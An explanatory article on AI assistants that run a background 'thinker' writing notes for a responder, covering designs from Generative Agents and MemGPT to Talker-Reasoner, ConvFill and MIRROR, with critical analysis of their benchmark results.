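# Persistent background reasoning in AI assistants: a separate thinking process that writes notes for a responder

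## What a background thinker and a responder are

In an AI assistant with persistent background reasoning, a language model keeps working through the information it has about a user or task while nobody is waiting for an answer. The assistant has two parts. The thinker runs in the background and writes notes to a shared memory, which may be a block of text, a folder of files or a database. The responder talks with the user and reads the notes when it composes a reply. This design is meant to help the responder answer better or faster, because some of the thinking is already done.

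### The ordinary chatbot

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and gives its size as one million tokens for most of Anthropic's recent models and 200,000 for others. Instructions, earlier messages, attached documents and the reply itself all count toward this limit. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

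A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation or task, and may contain many turns. An ordinary chatbot starts computing when the user's message arrives and stops at the last word of its reply, so it does nothing between turns. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the model must receive the earlier messages again along with the new one to continue the conversation. A coding agent may work for hours on a single message, but it too stops when the job is finished.

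*Interacting with Thoughtful AI* (Liu, Xia and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks a chatbot for help planning a surprise birthday party. The chatbot lists the usual steps, then does nothing more until the user writes again. If the user later realises that the party needs a cheap vegan restaurant for six in New York, they have to send a new message spelling that out.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For some years, the usual practice was to discard this text once the reply was complete. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which messages and replies carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. Practice has since shifted. Anthropic keeps old reasoning in the conversation by default on newer models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5, but still strips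 it on earlier ones.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests how much discarding reasoning used to hurt performance. The benchmark consists of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the test software deleted its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. It scored 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, when the software kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead. OpenAI reports the gain only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much came from keeping the reasoning. The company uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

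The newest models keep their reasoning from one message to the next, so the complaint that chatbots forget it is out of date for them, but that reasoning is still tied to one conversation. In the simplest scheme that Anthropic recommends for condensing a long conversation, the application continues from a summary, none of the earlier reasoning remains, and the model thinks afresh. A new session loses even more. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that each one "begins with no memory of what came before". A background thinker can still add work done while the user is away and notes that outlast the session.

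### The two-part design

*Continuous Inner Monologue*, an entry in an online catalogue of design patterns for AI agents, describes the general setup. It consists of the thinker, the responder, the shared memory and a scheduler, which is ordinary program code that controls when the thinker runs. When a user sends a message, the responder reads the shared memory and replies, and the program adds the exchange to a log. Later, the scheduler starts the thinker, which reads the recent log and its own earlier notes, reasons about them, writes new notes and stops. The thinker and the responder never call each other, so the user never waits for the thinker. The same model can fill both roles if each role has its own instructions and context window.

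Suppose a user asks on Monday for ideas for a Thai dinner she is giving on Saturday. She mentions in passing that peanuts gave her hives last month and that her doctor has told her to avoid them. The responder suggests some dishes and the session ends. The program saves the exchange in the raw log, the unedited record of what both sides wrote.

That night the scheduler starts the thinker, which reads Monday's log and leaves a note: "Allergic to peanuts (doctor's advice, mentioned Monday). Cooking Thai food for guests on Saturday. Pad thai and satay usually contain peanuts." The user never said the last sentence. The thinker added it by combining two of her remarks with the model's general knowledge of food.

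On Friday she opens a new session and asks for a shopping list for tomorrow's pad thai, without mentioning the allergy. The responder's context window contains her request and the note, but nothing else from Monday. The responder lists toasted sunflower seeds instead of peanuts and explains why.

If the thinker had worded the note slightly differently, as "allergic to nuts", the result would have been worse. The responder might have kept almonds and cashews out of her recipes for months, and she would have had little chance of finding out why unless she could read the note.

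Working versions can be very simple. *Monologue* (2025), a developer's account of a home-made system, describes a background program that watches a log file. When the file changes, the program loads the recent log, a description of the assistant's persona and its own previous notes, then prompts a language model to write a long reflection and a few sentences of direct guidance. It stores the reflection separately and saves the guidance in a small file, which the main program copies into the responder's instructions before each reply.

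### Three neighbouring techniques

An assistant without a thinker could have searched its old chats on Friday. Plain retrieval like this finds stored passages that resemble the current topic and copies them into the context window. *Ambient Associative Memory* describes an agent that automatically runs such a search every time it uses a tool and receives the three best matches as snippets of eight to twelve words. The search adds no new reasoning, since every snippet is text that was already in the store. In the example, a search for "pad thai shopping list" might miss Monday's remark about hives. Even if it found the remark, the responder would have to draw the conclusion itself while the user waited. A capable model could easily do that for one allergy, but the case for a thinker is stronger when a conclusion depends on many records, none of which looks much like the question.

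A model reasoning inside a turn has the user's request to work from, while a background thinker has to predict which conclusions will be useful, so some of its work will be wasted. But reasoning inside a turn delays the reply and can use only what is in the context window.

Writing a note differs from retraining, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Putting the allergy into the weights would take a training run, and afterwards nobody could read the fact directly from the weights or cleanly remove it. A note leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone with access can read, correct or delete it. A deleted note has no further effect on new sessions.

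### Forerunners from 2023

The idea of having a model write conclusions for its own later use goes back at least to Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They filled a simulated village with 25 characters, each run by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and kept for each character a timestamped log of what it had seen and done. When a character had to act, the program picked records from the log by a simple score:

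score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record. Importance comes from the model's rating of the event, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation.

This worked badly for questions that needed judgement. When a student character named Klaus was asked whom he would spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added a step they called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program showed the model the latest 100 records and asked for three broad questions they could answer. It retrieved records for each question,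 then asked the model for insights and the numbers of the records that supported them. The program stored these insights in the log beside the ordinary records, with pointers to their evidence. When Klaus had access to reflections such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research", he chose Maria, who also does research.

To test the parts of the design, 100 people ranked the characters' interview answers by believability. On a chess-style rating scale, the full system scored 29.89 and the version without access to reflections scored 26.88, each with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The gap is clear, but believability in a game is not the same as accuracy about a real person. The characters also embellished their memories. One character, Isabella, received so many suggestions for her party that she gradually adopted other villagers' interests. Park and colleagues also warned of "memory hacking",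 the use of a crafted conversation to convince an agent that something had happened when it had not. Later work on assistants has had to deal with both problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, still covers the same basic pattern of a log, a retrieval score and a reflection step.

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues used written reflection to help an agent learn from failure. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model writes down what went wrong and what to try next. The agent reads these notes on its next attempt. Over repeated attempts, the agent with reflection completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. *Reflexion* usually kept only one to three notes to fit the context window, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still caps the list at three.

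One of their comparisons helps show whether a thinker is useful, because it tested whether a written reflection adds anything to the transcript it came from. On questions that require reasoning over several passages, they gave one agent the transcript of its last attempt and another the transcript plus a written reflection on it. The agent with the reflection scored eight percentage points higher. However, it also learned after each attempt whether its answer was right. Assistants rarely get that feedback, so a thinker that reviews Monday's conversation usually has to work without it.

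*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) contributed the shared memory and an early scheduler. Its design borrows from operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and outside databases serve as the disk. When the window is about 70% full, the system inserts a warning, and the model can save important facts to a block of notes or to an archive. When the window is full, the system replaces older messages with a summary but keeps the originals in a searchable store. Timed events can also start the model on a regular schedule, so that it runs, in the paper's word, "unprompted".

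Packer and colleagues tested recall with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% correctly with MemGPT, which let it search the full record. The comparison provides little evidence about background thinking, because the model searched after the question arrived, but it shows how much a summary can lose. MemGPT's weak point is that it relies on the model to judge what to store and fetch. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that has archived a critical fact and lost track of its existence. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

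In MemGPT one model both talks to the user and tends the notes. Later designs hand the two jobs to separate processes.

### How the designs differ

Designs differ most visibly in when the thinker runs. It may run alongside the conversation, or between turns, as in *MIRROR* (2025). In sleep-time compute, it works through known material before a question about it arrives. In the "dreaming" of Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it reviews past sessions on a schedule. Some assistants keep it running almost constantly. Frequent runs keep the notes fresh but cost more. *Continuous Inner Monologue* suggests that gaps of less than about 30 seconds are too short for useful work, and that a thinker which takes more than 30% of the total computing bill should run less often or do less each time. These are one author's rules of thumb, with no data behind them, but a thinker with no spending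 limit does keep adding to the bill whether or not anyone reads its notes.

Designs also differ in whether the thinker sees the raw log or only earlier notes. If the user wrote "allergic to peanuts" and the thinker recorded "allergic to nuts", it can find the mistake by rereading the log. Without the log, it has nothing to check its notes against, and each round of summarising can carry the mistake forward.

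The thinker can either add to its old notes or replace them. The program in *Generative Agents* appends each reflection and keeps the old ones, which preserves a history but lets stale and contradictory notes pile up. *Continuous Inner Monologue* recommends that the thinker rewrite a single text of at most 500 tokens on every run, because it must read its previous text each time and a growing text makes every run more expensive. Rewriting keeps the notes short but can lose a correct detail, which nobody can recover without the raw log.

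Someone also has to decide who may read the notes. In the home-made system above, the guidance shapes every reply, but "the user never sees this explicitly" (*Monologue*). Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can review that system's changes before they take effect. Ordinary chatbots also hide some of their reasoning. OpenAI, for example, gives developers a summary of its models' reasoning and withholds the raw text. But reasoning within a turn leads directly to a reply that the user can question right away, while a conclusion saved in background notes may affect answers for months.

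The case for a background thinker therefore depends on what it adds over a model that thinks only when asked, now that such a model can keep its reasoning through a session and search old sessions. It also depends on what users, and the people responsible for the system, lose when part of the reasoning moves out of the user's sight.

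## Reasoning while the assistant is talking: Talker-Reasoner and its successors

The thinker in the dinner example worked overnight, but a thinker can also work during the conversation, so that its notes reach the responder a message or two later. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes such a system at Google DeepMind, called Talker-Reasoner. The Talker is the responder and the Reasoner is the thinker, a split that follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Developers of voice assistants have since adopted the name Talker-Reasoner.

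### What each part reads and writes

The shared memory holds the conversation history and a "belief", a structured note about the user. The researchers built a sleep coach as their test case, and clinicians helped them choose the note's fields, such as the user's main sleep concern, goals, habits and bedroom environment. The note also records the current coaching phase (understanding the user, setting goals or planning).

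When a message arrives, the responder produces a reply. In slightly simplified notation:

uₜ₊₁ ~ Talker(u | mₜ₊₁, b, H, I(b))

Here, u is the reply, m is the user's newest message, b the latest note in memory, H the conversation history and I the instructions. The sign ~ means the model samples the reply from a probability distribution. The instructions depend on the note because the sleep coach has a separate set for each phase.

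The thinker works in a loop and chooses one action a at a time:

a ~ Reasoner(a | s₁, …, sₙ, mₜ)

The thinker works in steps, and the number of steps varies with the problem. Each step contains a thought, a tool call such as a web search, the result of that call and a partial note. After these steps, the thinker combines the partial notes into a new note and saves it.

This problem arises because the newest finished note covers message t at best when the responder answers message t+1. The reply will usually still fit the conversation, because the responder reads the new message and the history itself. The reply lacks only what the thinker has not yet concluded or looked up. Both parts of the sleep coach ran on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so any speed advantage came from giving the responder less to do.

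### The stale-belief problem

In one sample conversation, a user complains about noise and light in the bedroom and asks for a plan. The note in memory still lists the phase as "understanding". The responder immediately writes a list of generic tips without looking up any resources, which Christakopoulou and colleagues call a "snap judgement". The timeline below illustrates the choice between replying immediately and waiting for the thinker, using invented timings of one second for the responder and eight for the thinker.

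| Time | If the responder does not wait | If the responder waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The user asks for a plan and the thinker starts | The user asks for a plan and the thinker starts |
| 1 s | The responder reads the old note and sends generic tips | The user sees nothing |
| 8 s | The thinker saves a new note with a plan and video links | The thinker saves the same note |
| 9 s | The user has the tips but no links | The responder sends the plan and the links |

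If the user writes again at second 5, a responder that does not wait for the reasoner will answer the second message from the same outdated note. If it waits every time, it will be no faster than a single model that reasons before each reply.

Christakopoulou and colleagues make the responder wait for the thinker only in the planning phase. An old note does little harm while the responder, acting as a coach, is still asking about the user's bedroom, but a plan with resources needs the thinker's tool calls. When the user next wrote, asking for smaller steps and resources, the note gave the phase as "planning", so the responder waited for the thinker's plan and copied it out, including videos about calming wall colours.

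This rule is weak because the responder learns whether to wait by reading the note, which may itself be out of date, as it was when the user first asked for a plan. The researchers leave to future work a responder that can tell from the message alone whether it needs the thinker. *Jarvis* (2026), a voice system, makes a similar decision with a trained gate that chooses, for every second of audio, whether to keep listening, let the fast model answer or hand the turn to the slow one.

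The sleep-coach study consists of sample conversations. It does not measure delays or compare the system with a single model, so it shows how the mechanism works and fails but not whether users get better advice. The system's memory can hold information across sessions, but the samples do not test whether a note from one session improves the next.

### Passing conclusions into ongoing speech

A long silence is more awkward in speech than in a text chat. In *Thinking While Speaking*, the responder therefore starts talking at once and takes in the thinker's conclusions partway through its reply. Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues released the work in November 2025 and later updated it with 2026 models.

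ConvFill sends the user's transcribed words to a thinker and a responder at the same time. The thinker is a large model such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It reasons, calls tools and puts short factual statements into a queue. The responder, a small model that runs on a laptop, builds its reply one phrase at a time. If the queue holds a statement, the responder turns it into conversational speech. If the queue is empty and the responder has run out of things to say, the program inserts a marker for silence, and the responder produces a filler phrase that fits the conversation.

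The responder has to avoid guessing the answer in its filler. The researchers trained it on 290,571 examples written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude often included facts from later statements in earlier filler, so the researchers regenerated each conversation until it passed a set of automatic checks. On two sets of factual questions, an automatic checker still found that 2% to 13% of the trained responders' filler phrases, depending on the model, contradicted something the thinker supplied.

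Across seven responders and three thinkers, the accuracy of the final answers to these questions was at most 6.3% below that of the thinker's own statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already lost some accuracy before the responder answered, scoring 7.4% lower on the harder question set when it had to write for the queue than when it answered normally.

In live tests with 18 people, the assistant's first complete sentence took 0.5 seconds in plain conversation, while the thinker's first statement took 2.9 seconds. When the thinker had to search an email inbox, the first sentence still took 0.5 seconds, but the thinker's first statement took 7.2. The first sentence is often filler, so the user still has to wait for the thinker to find the fact they asked for.

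Participants rated ConvFill's speed at 4.24 out of 5, against 3.46 for a large model working alone. They rated it lower for naturalness, 3.83 against 4.41, and were almost equally satisfied with the two systems overall. ConvFill did best on questions that required a database search, where 12 of the 18 participants ranked it first. They had no clear preference on the slower email task. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that filler helps most during medium-length waits and becomes tiresome during longer ones. They also point out a safety gap, because the responder speaks its filler before the thinker's safeguards take effect.

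In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues at Meta (2026) replaced empty filler phrases with short progress remarks drawn from the reasoning so far. On spoken mathematics problems, a version that reasoned before speaking left 12.82 seconds of silence and was 88.5% accurate. The version with remarks left 0.36 seconds of silence and was 87.6% accurate.

The program starts a new remark when the speech runs out and cancels the remaining ones when the answer is ready. Without this rule, the remarks delayed the finished answer by 19.92 seconds. With it, the delay was still 4.34 seconds because the program lets the current remark finish. Raters nevertheless preferred the talking version to a silent one in 85.3% of comparisons, though this doesn't show that progress remarks are better than a simple "let me think".

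### Thinking ahead about the user's reply

ConvFill's thinker starts after the user finishes speaking, but some systems start earlier. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) describes a thinker that runs at fixed intervals while the user talks and writes its reasoning and tool requests to a shared state. The thinker doesn't process words spoken during a run until the next one, so its conclusions can become outdated within a single sentence. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) also points out that a short question leaves little time for this kind of thinking.

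Like MIRROR, which has its own talker and thinker, the system in *Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) works between turns. Its thinker starts before the user has said anything and uses the pause to predict the next message, much as sleep-time compute can predict questions about a document. In a pilot study, models reached their best accuracy on medical diagnosis with about 400 tokens of reasoning per reply, which takes about four seconds. At the speed the researchers assume, a user who takes ten seconds to type an answer leaves time for roughly a thousand tokens.

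After each reply, the model lists two or three messages the user might send next and drafts its reasoning and reply to each. When the real message arrives, the program stops any unfinished draft and uses a small language model to find the prediction closest in meaning. The program must then decide how much of the matching draft to keep.

It decides token by token. For each token in the draft, the main model calculates how probable that token is after the real message, and the program compares this with its probability after the predicted one:

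chance of keeping the token = min(1, L × p(token | real message) / p(token | predicted message))

L controls leniency, and the researchers set it to 5. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.8 after the predicted message. If the real message lowers this to 0.4, the formula gives 1 and the token stays. If it falls to 0.04, the token has a 25% chance of staying. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and the model continues writing from there. This saves time because a model can check many existing tokens at once but must write new ones one at a time.

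In a simulated consultation, the program kept all of one draft and almost none of another. The doctor model asked whether lifting the hand with the palm down made the pain worse. The patient said yes, as the model had predicted, so the program kept all 113 tokens of the draft, including the next question. Earlier, the model had asked where the pain was and predicted the shoulder and upper arm, but the patient pointed to the forearm near the elbow. The program kept six of that draft's 81 tokens, the opening fragment "The patient has", and the model took 0.84 seconds to write the rest.

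Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, when reasoning starts after the user's message and when it starts before.

| Task | Real message was among the predictions | Accuracy, after → ahead | Average delay, after → ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an object with yes-or-no questions | 97.9% | 81.1% → 82.7% | 2.15 s → 1.03 s |
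| Diagnosing a patient | 58.1% | 46.7% → 47.4% | 2.56 s → 1.43 s |
| Clarifying a vague request | 35.8% | 83.0% → 83.7% | 3.04 s → 2.32 s |

Thinking ahead changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction across all four models tested. The method produces a reasoned answer sooner but does not make it much more accurate. Reasoning itself did improve accuracy. Without it, Qwen3.6-27B diagnosed only 35.5% of patients correctly.

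The time saved depends on how predictable the user is. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong predictions in the guessing game, the average delay rose to 2.56 seconds, longer than with no thinking ahead. Accuracy held up because the program threw the unsuitable text away.

The gain also grows as a dialogue goes on. The researchers divided each conversation into five equal stages and found that the program kept many more tokens in the later ones. They offer two likely reasons. First, the topic narrows, so the next message is easier to predict. A patient can describe a first symptom in many ways, but near the end the doctor is often asking for a yes or a no. Second, the reasoning draws on a longer history, so one new message changes less of it.

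The researchers simulated these delays by dividing the number of newly written tokens by a fixed speed of 100 per second, which leaves out the time needed to check the draft. A language model played the users and was told to keep each patient's answers under 20 words. Real patients ramble more, so their replies would probably be harder to predict. The method also uses more computation, because the model drafts replies to several possible messages and the user sends only one.

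For a system that keeps notes, the most useful part of this work may be that the program tests every token before using it. A Talker-Reasoner responder has no test of whether an old note still fits the new message. But the formula for the test requires that the model judging the draft also wrote it. It would not transfer directly to notes that one model writes for another, or to a false fact about a user.

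The tests of both successors also provide little evidence about memory across sessions. ConvFill's responder uses context from only one turn back, and the drafts in *Don't Wait to Reply* last for a single pause. If a user returned the next day, the conversation would be as hard to predict as it was at the start.

### Fast and slow models in voice products

In July 2026 OpenAI brought the split between a fast and a slow model to ChatGPT, whose voice and dictation features more than 150 million people use each week. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, the voice model passes the task to a larger model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking until the result comes back. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a similar ability to search while speaking and listening.

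In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain how the company keeps the wait short. When a voice session begins, the system loads the opening context into the larger model so that it is ready before the first difficult question. They still found that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", and they also had to speed up the searches and tool calls.

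In their account, the system treats the newest part of the transcript as provisional because people talk over each other. Its wording and speaker labels can change as more audio arrives. The app displays this provisional version, while OpenAI's analytics use the final one. A thinker that took notes from the provisional text during live speech could therefore record something the user never said.

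These products mostly use the slow model on request, so its role is narrower than that of the thinker in the sleep coach. In *The talker-reasoner pattern for voice agents*, a guide from LiveKit, which provides tools for building such assistants, the slow model receives the delegated question but not the conversation history. This reduces the text it processes each turn, but it has no information about the user beyond what the fast model passes on. The guide tells developers to forbid the fast model from guessing at the delegated question. LiveKit advises against the pattern for prices and medical guidance, where the assistant must verify an answer before speaking, and recommends a brief pause instead.

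## Reasoning between turns: the MIRROR system

Text conversations have longer pauses than spoken ones because people take time to read a reply and type the next message. *MIRROR*, which Nicole Hsing of the San Francisco company Arcarae released in 2025 and later revised, uses those pauses to rewrite a note about the user after every reply.

Hsing designed MIRROR to address a failure in which a user mentions a severe allergy or a traumatic accident, the conversation moves on, and a few messages later the assistant recommends something dangerous for that person. The earlier message is usually still in the context window, so the model has the information but fails to use it.

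### What happens after each reply

MIRROR's thinker makes two model calls after each reply. In the first, which Hsing names the Inner Monologue Manager, the model reads the conversation and its own earlier monologue, then writes three strands of one to three sentences each. One strand covers the user's goals, one contains reasoning about patterns and implications, and one records facts and preferences. Hsing instructs the model to associate loosely, with incomplete sentences and "occasional tangents".

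The model writes the strands one after another in a single output, although Hsing describes them as parallel. A guess in one strand can therefore influence the next, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the guess is right.

The second call, the Cognitive Controller, turns the strands into a first-person narrative of at most 3,000 tokens, which replaces the previous one. Hsing asks the controller for the most important facts, the likely direction of the next turn, a response strategy and possible pitfalls. The controller sees the new strands and the old narrative but not the conversation. Hsing reasons that withholding the conversation forces the controller to compress and keeps other text from diluting important facts.

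In simplified notation, after turn t:

Sₜ = Monologue(Hₜ, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Nₜ = Controller(Sₜ, Nₜ₋₁)

uₜ₊₁ = Responder(mₜ₊₁, Hₜ, Nₜ)

H is the conversation, S the strands, N the narrative, m the user's message and u the reply. The program trims the monologue's history to about 10,000 tokens, giving priority to recent entries.

The responder has no narrative for its first reply. Later narratives never cover the message it is answering, much like the notes in Talker-Reasoner. Hsing tells the responder to answer the new message first and use the narrative as background. The user doesn't see the strands or the narrative.

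During the benchmark runs, the program waited for the thinker to finish before sending the next message. In live use, someone who types quickly could get a reply based on an older narrative. According to the documentation for *MIRROR*'s code, background jobs conflicted on only 0.8% of turns.

### Cost and delay

Hsing estimates that the thinker adds at most 13,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens per turn. At the paper's prices, this adds up to $0.0028 per turn for Llama 4 Scout, $0.0172 for Mistral Medium 3, $0.0925 for GPT-4o and $0.129 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

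Typical token use is probably lower, since the strands are short and the one full narrative in the paper is a few hundred words long. But the estimate leaves out the old narrative, which the controller reads, and the new one, which the responder reads. Each could add as many as 3,000 tokens.

To measure delay, Hsing simulated a user who types 40 words a minute and reads 250. Over 400 turns, GPT-4o took an average of 2.52 seconds to reply with MIRROR and 2.06 seconds without it. The slowest reply took 13.24 seconds with MIRROR and 10.23 seconds without it. The paper's table lists the difference between the slowest replies as 301 milliseconds, apparently a mistake for 3.01 seconds.

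### Rewriting the note or adding to it

Suppose a thinker appended 200 tokens after every turn instead of rewriting its note. The note would reach 3,000 tokens after 15 turns and 20,000 after 100. The responder also has to read the whole note each time, so the total reading over n turns is:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100n(n + 1)

Over 100 turns, that is about a million tokens. A note capped at 3,000 tokens would use at most 300,000. But the cap applies only to the note, and the responder also reads the conversation, which keeps growing.

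The drawback is that any rewrite can drop a fact. If each rewrite independently had a 99% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have only a 37% chance of lasting through 100 rewrites (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), whereas an appended line would still be there. MIRROR should do better than this simple model suggests, because the monologue call can recover a lost fact while the conversation is still in its context.

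Hsing (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, acknowledges choosing to rewrite the note for theoretical reasons, without testing this against letting it accumulate. Other researchers' results give some reason for concern about rewriting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) separates three kinds of harm: the loss from the first summary, the influence of flawed notes on later ones, and the damage from repeatedly editing entries in place. A memory that could add and delete entries did better than one that could only add them, so deletion was not the problem. The study predicts that fewer, larger updates should do less harm, whereas MIRROR rewrites after every turn.

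*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which append-only memory stores did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept accuracy up. The paper also cites tests in which programs that shorten an agent's working context by rewriting it kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Adding a separate step that extracted the constraints and pinned them in place preserved most of them.

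*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a middle course, in which memory is a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the model, and an update changes only the relevant items. This seems better for safety facts, because a line about an allergy could stay word for word while the thinker revised its notes on what the user wants next.

### The theories behind the design

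Hsing drew the design partly from theories of the human mind. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In MIRROR, the strands represent the specialised processes and the narrative represents the workspace. The monologue imitates inner speech, which Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, defines as the "silent conversation with the self that many people report". The program removes the prompts from the monologue history, leaving only the model's words, so it reads like one continuous train of thought. Hsing writes, "We do not claim MIRROR is conscious", and presents the system as a way to test what such theories predict about behaviour. One prediction is that the narrative helps most when a fact from earlier in the conversation has to compete with other people's wishes.

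### The CURATe test

Hsing tested MIRROR on the benchmark from *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024). Each test conversation has five turns. In the first, the user gives four personal facts, including a critical one, which is a severe allergy, a severe phobia, a physical constraint or a trauma trigger. The user asks trivia questions for the next three turns, then asks about an activity that conflicts with the critical fact, usually with some enthusiasm, as in "Should we seize this rare opportunity to...".

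The five scenarios have 337 conversations each, or 1,685 in all. Scenario 1 involves only the user. Scenarios 2, 3 and 4 add one, two and three people who want to do the dangerous thing. Scenario 5 adds three people with unrelated preferences. Alberts and colleagues mention a conflict between a severe peanut allergy and a love of pad thai, which is similar to the earlier dinner example.

The language model Llama 3.1 405B judges the replies. It receives the critical fact, the request and the reply, but not the trivia. A reply passes if it explicitly acknowledges the fact and accounts for it appropriately, even if it does not advise against the activity.

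Across seven models, average success rose from 69% to 84% with MIRROR. With 1,685 conversations per model, random variation in a success rate is only about one percentage point, so chance is a poor explanation for a gain of 15 points. Hsing also ran each part of the thinker alone:

| Model | No thinker | Controller only | Strands only | Full MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 87% | 78% | 82% |
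| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 84% | 79% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73% | 83% | 79% | 91% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72% | 89% | 83% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65% | 75% | 65% | 82% |
| Average | 69% | 81% | 75% | 84% |

The controller alone accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with the controller alone (87%) than with the full system (82%). Hsing suggests that some larger models already do enough internal processing to gain little from the strands. The strands may also have hurt performance, because in the full system the controller receives information about the latest turn only through them, so anything they omit or distort affects the narrative.

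### The 156% figure

The code page for *MIRROR* begins its key results with a "156% relative improvement" in scenarios with conflicting preferences. That figure comes only from Gemini 1.5 Pro in Scenario 4, which rose from 32% to 82%, a gain of 50 points, or 156% of 32. The same page gives an average relative improvement of 40.6% for that scenario. GPT-4o fell from 66% to 64% in Scenario 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

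Gemini's results also strongly affect the overall pattern. Hsing argues that the gains concentrate where other people's wishes compete with the user's safety, as global workspace theory would predict. The table below gives the average gain in percentage points, calculated from each model's published results.

| Scenario | All seven models | Without Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1: user only | 14 | 16 |
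| 2: one conflicting person | 17 | 14 |
| 3: two conflicting people | 10 | 7 |
| 4: three conflicting people | 19 | 14 |
| 5: three people, no conflict | 16 | 16 |

Without Gemini, the largest gains are in the two scenarios with no conflict. *Through the Looking Glass* breaks the results down by scenario for only four of the seven models. The other three, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all improved most in Scenario 5. The results therefore give little support to the prediction about competing wishes, although they still show that the system helps.

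The scoring may explain part of this. Alberts and colleagues found that unclear answers were most common in Scenarios 1 and 5, at about 16% and 18%. Most of these were generic warnings that never mentioned the user's specific problem, and they did not count as passes. A narrative that repeats the problem just before the request could turn many such warnings into passes. That would be an improvement, but a smaller one than stopping the assistant from recommending something dangerous.

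### Would something simpler have worked?

A one-sentence instruction may provide much of MIRROR's benefit on this test. When Alberts and colleagues told models to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints" when making recommendations, average success in Scenario 3 across six models rose from 47.8% to 94.6%. In the same scenario, seven models averaged 84% with MIRROR, up from 74%. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups of models differ, but the instruction requires almost no extra computation, and Hsing did not include it as a baseline.

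The sentence tells the model exactly what the benchmark tests. Alberts and colleagues think a general instruction like this probably isn't enough for real conversations, where the relevant facts are less obvious and more spread out. A thinker might have a clearer advantage there, but CURATe does not test this, because the critical fact is in the first message of a five-turn conversation and the responder can read it throughout.

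A plain running summary would have been another useful baseline, and the controller-only version comes close to one. Hsing notes that the controller works without the conversation when the strands are present, which suggests that it reads the conversation itself when it runs alone. That would make it a summariser with extra instructions to plan the next reply. If so, most of MIRROR's gain may come from summarising the conversation after each turn. The strands add about three points on average.

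Results from another benchmark make this plausible. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of shortening a conversation on a multi-turn test called Lost-in-Conversation. Its results imply that two models scored about ten points higher working from an ordinary summary than from the full history. The test does not involve personal safety, but it shows that a short restatement can help a model even when its context window already contains the whole conversation.

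Hsing compared MIRROR with ordinary extended reasoning, in which the model thinks after the request arrives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75% without either, 77% with extended reasoning and 82% with MIRROR. In a 2026 conference abstract for *MIRROR*, Hsing takes this as evidence that how a system consolidates its experience determines how well it performs. The abstract gives no token counts for the two methods. MIRROR's thinker had already run after each of the four earlier turns, so MIRROR may have used considerably more computation. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tokens and include a version that uses them to write a plain summary.

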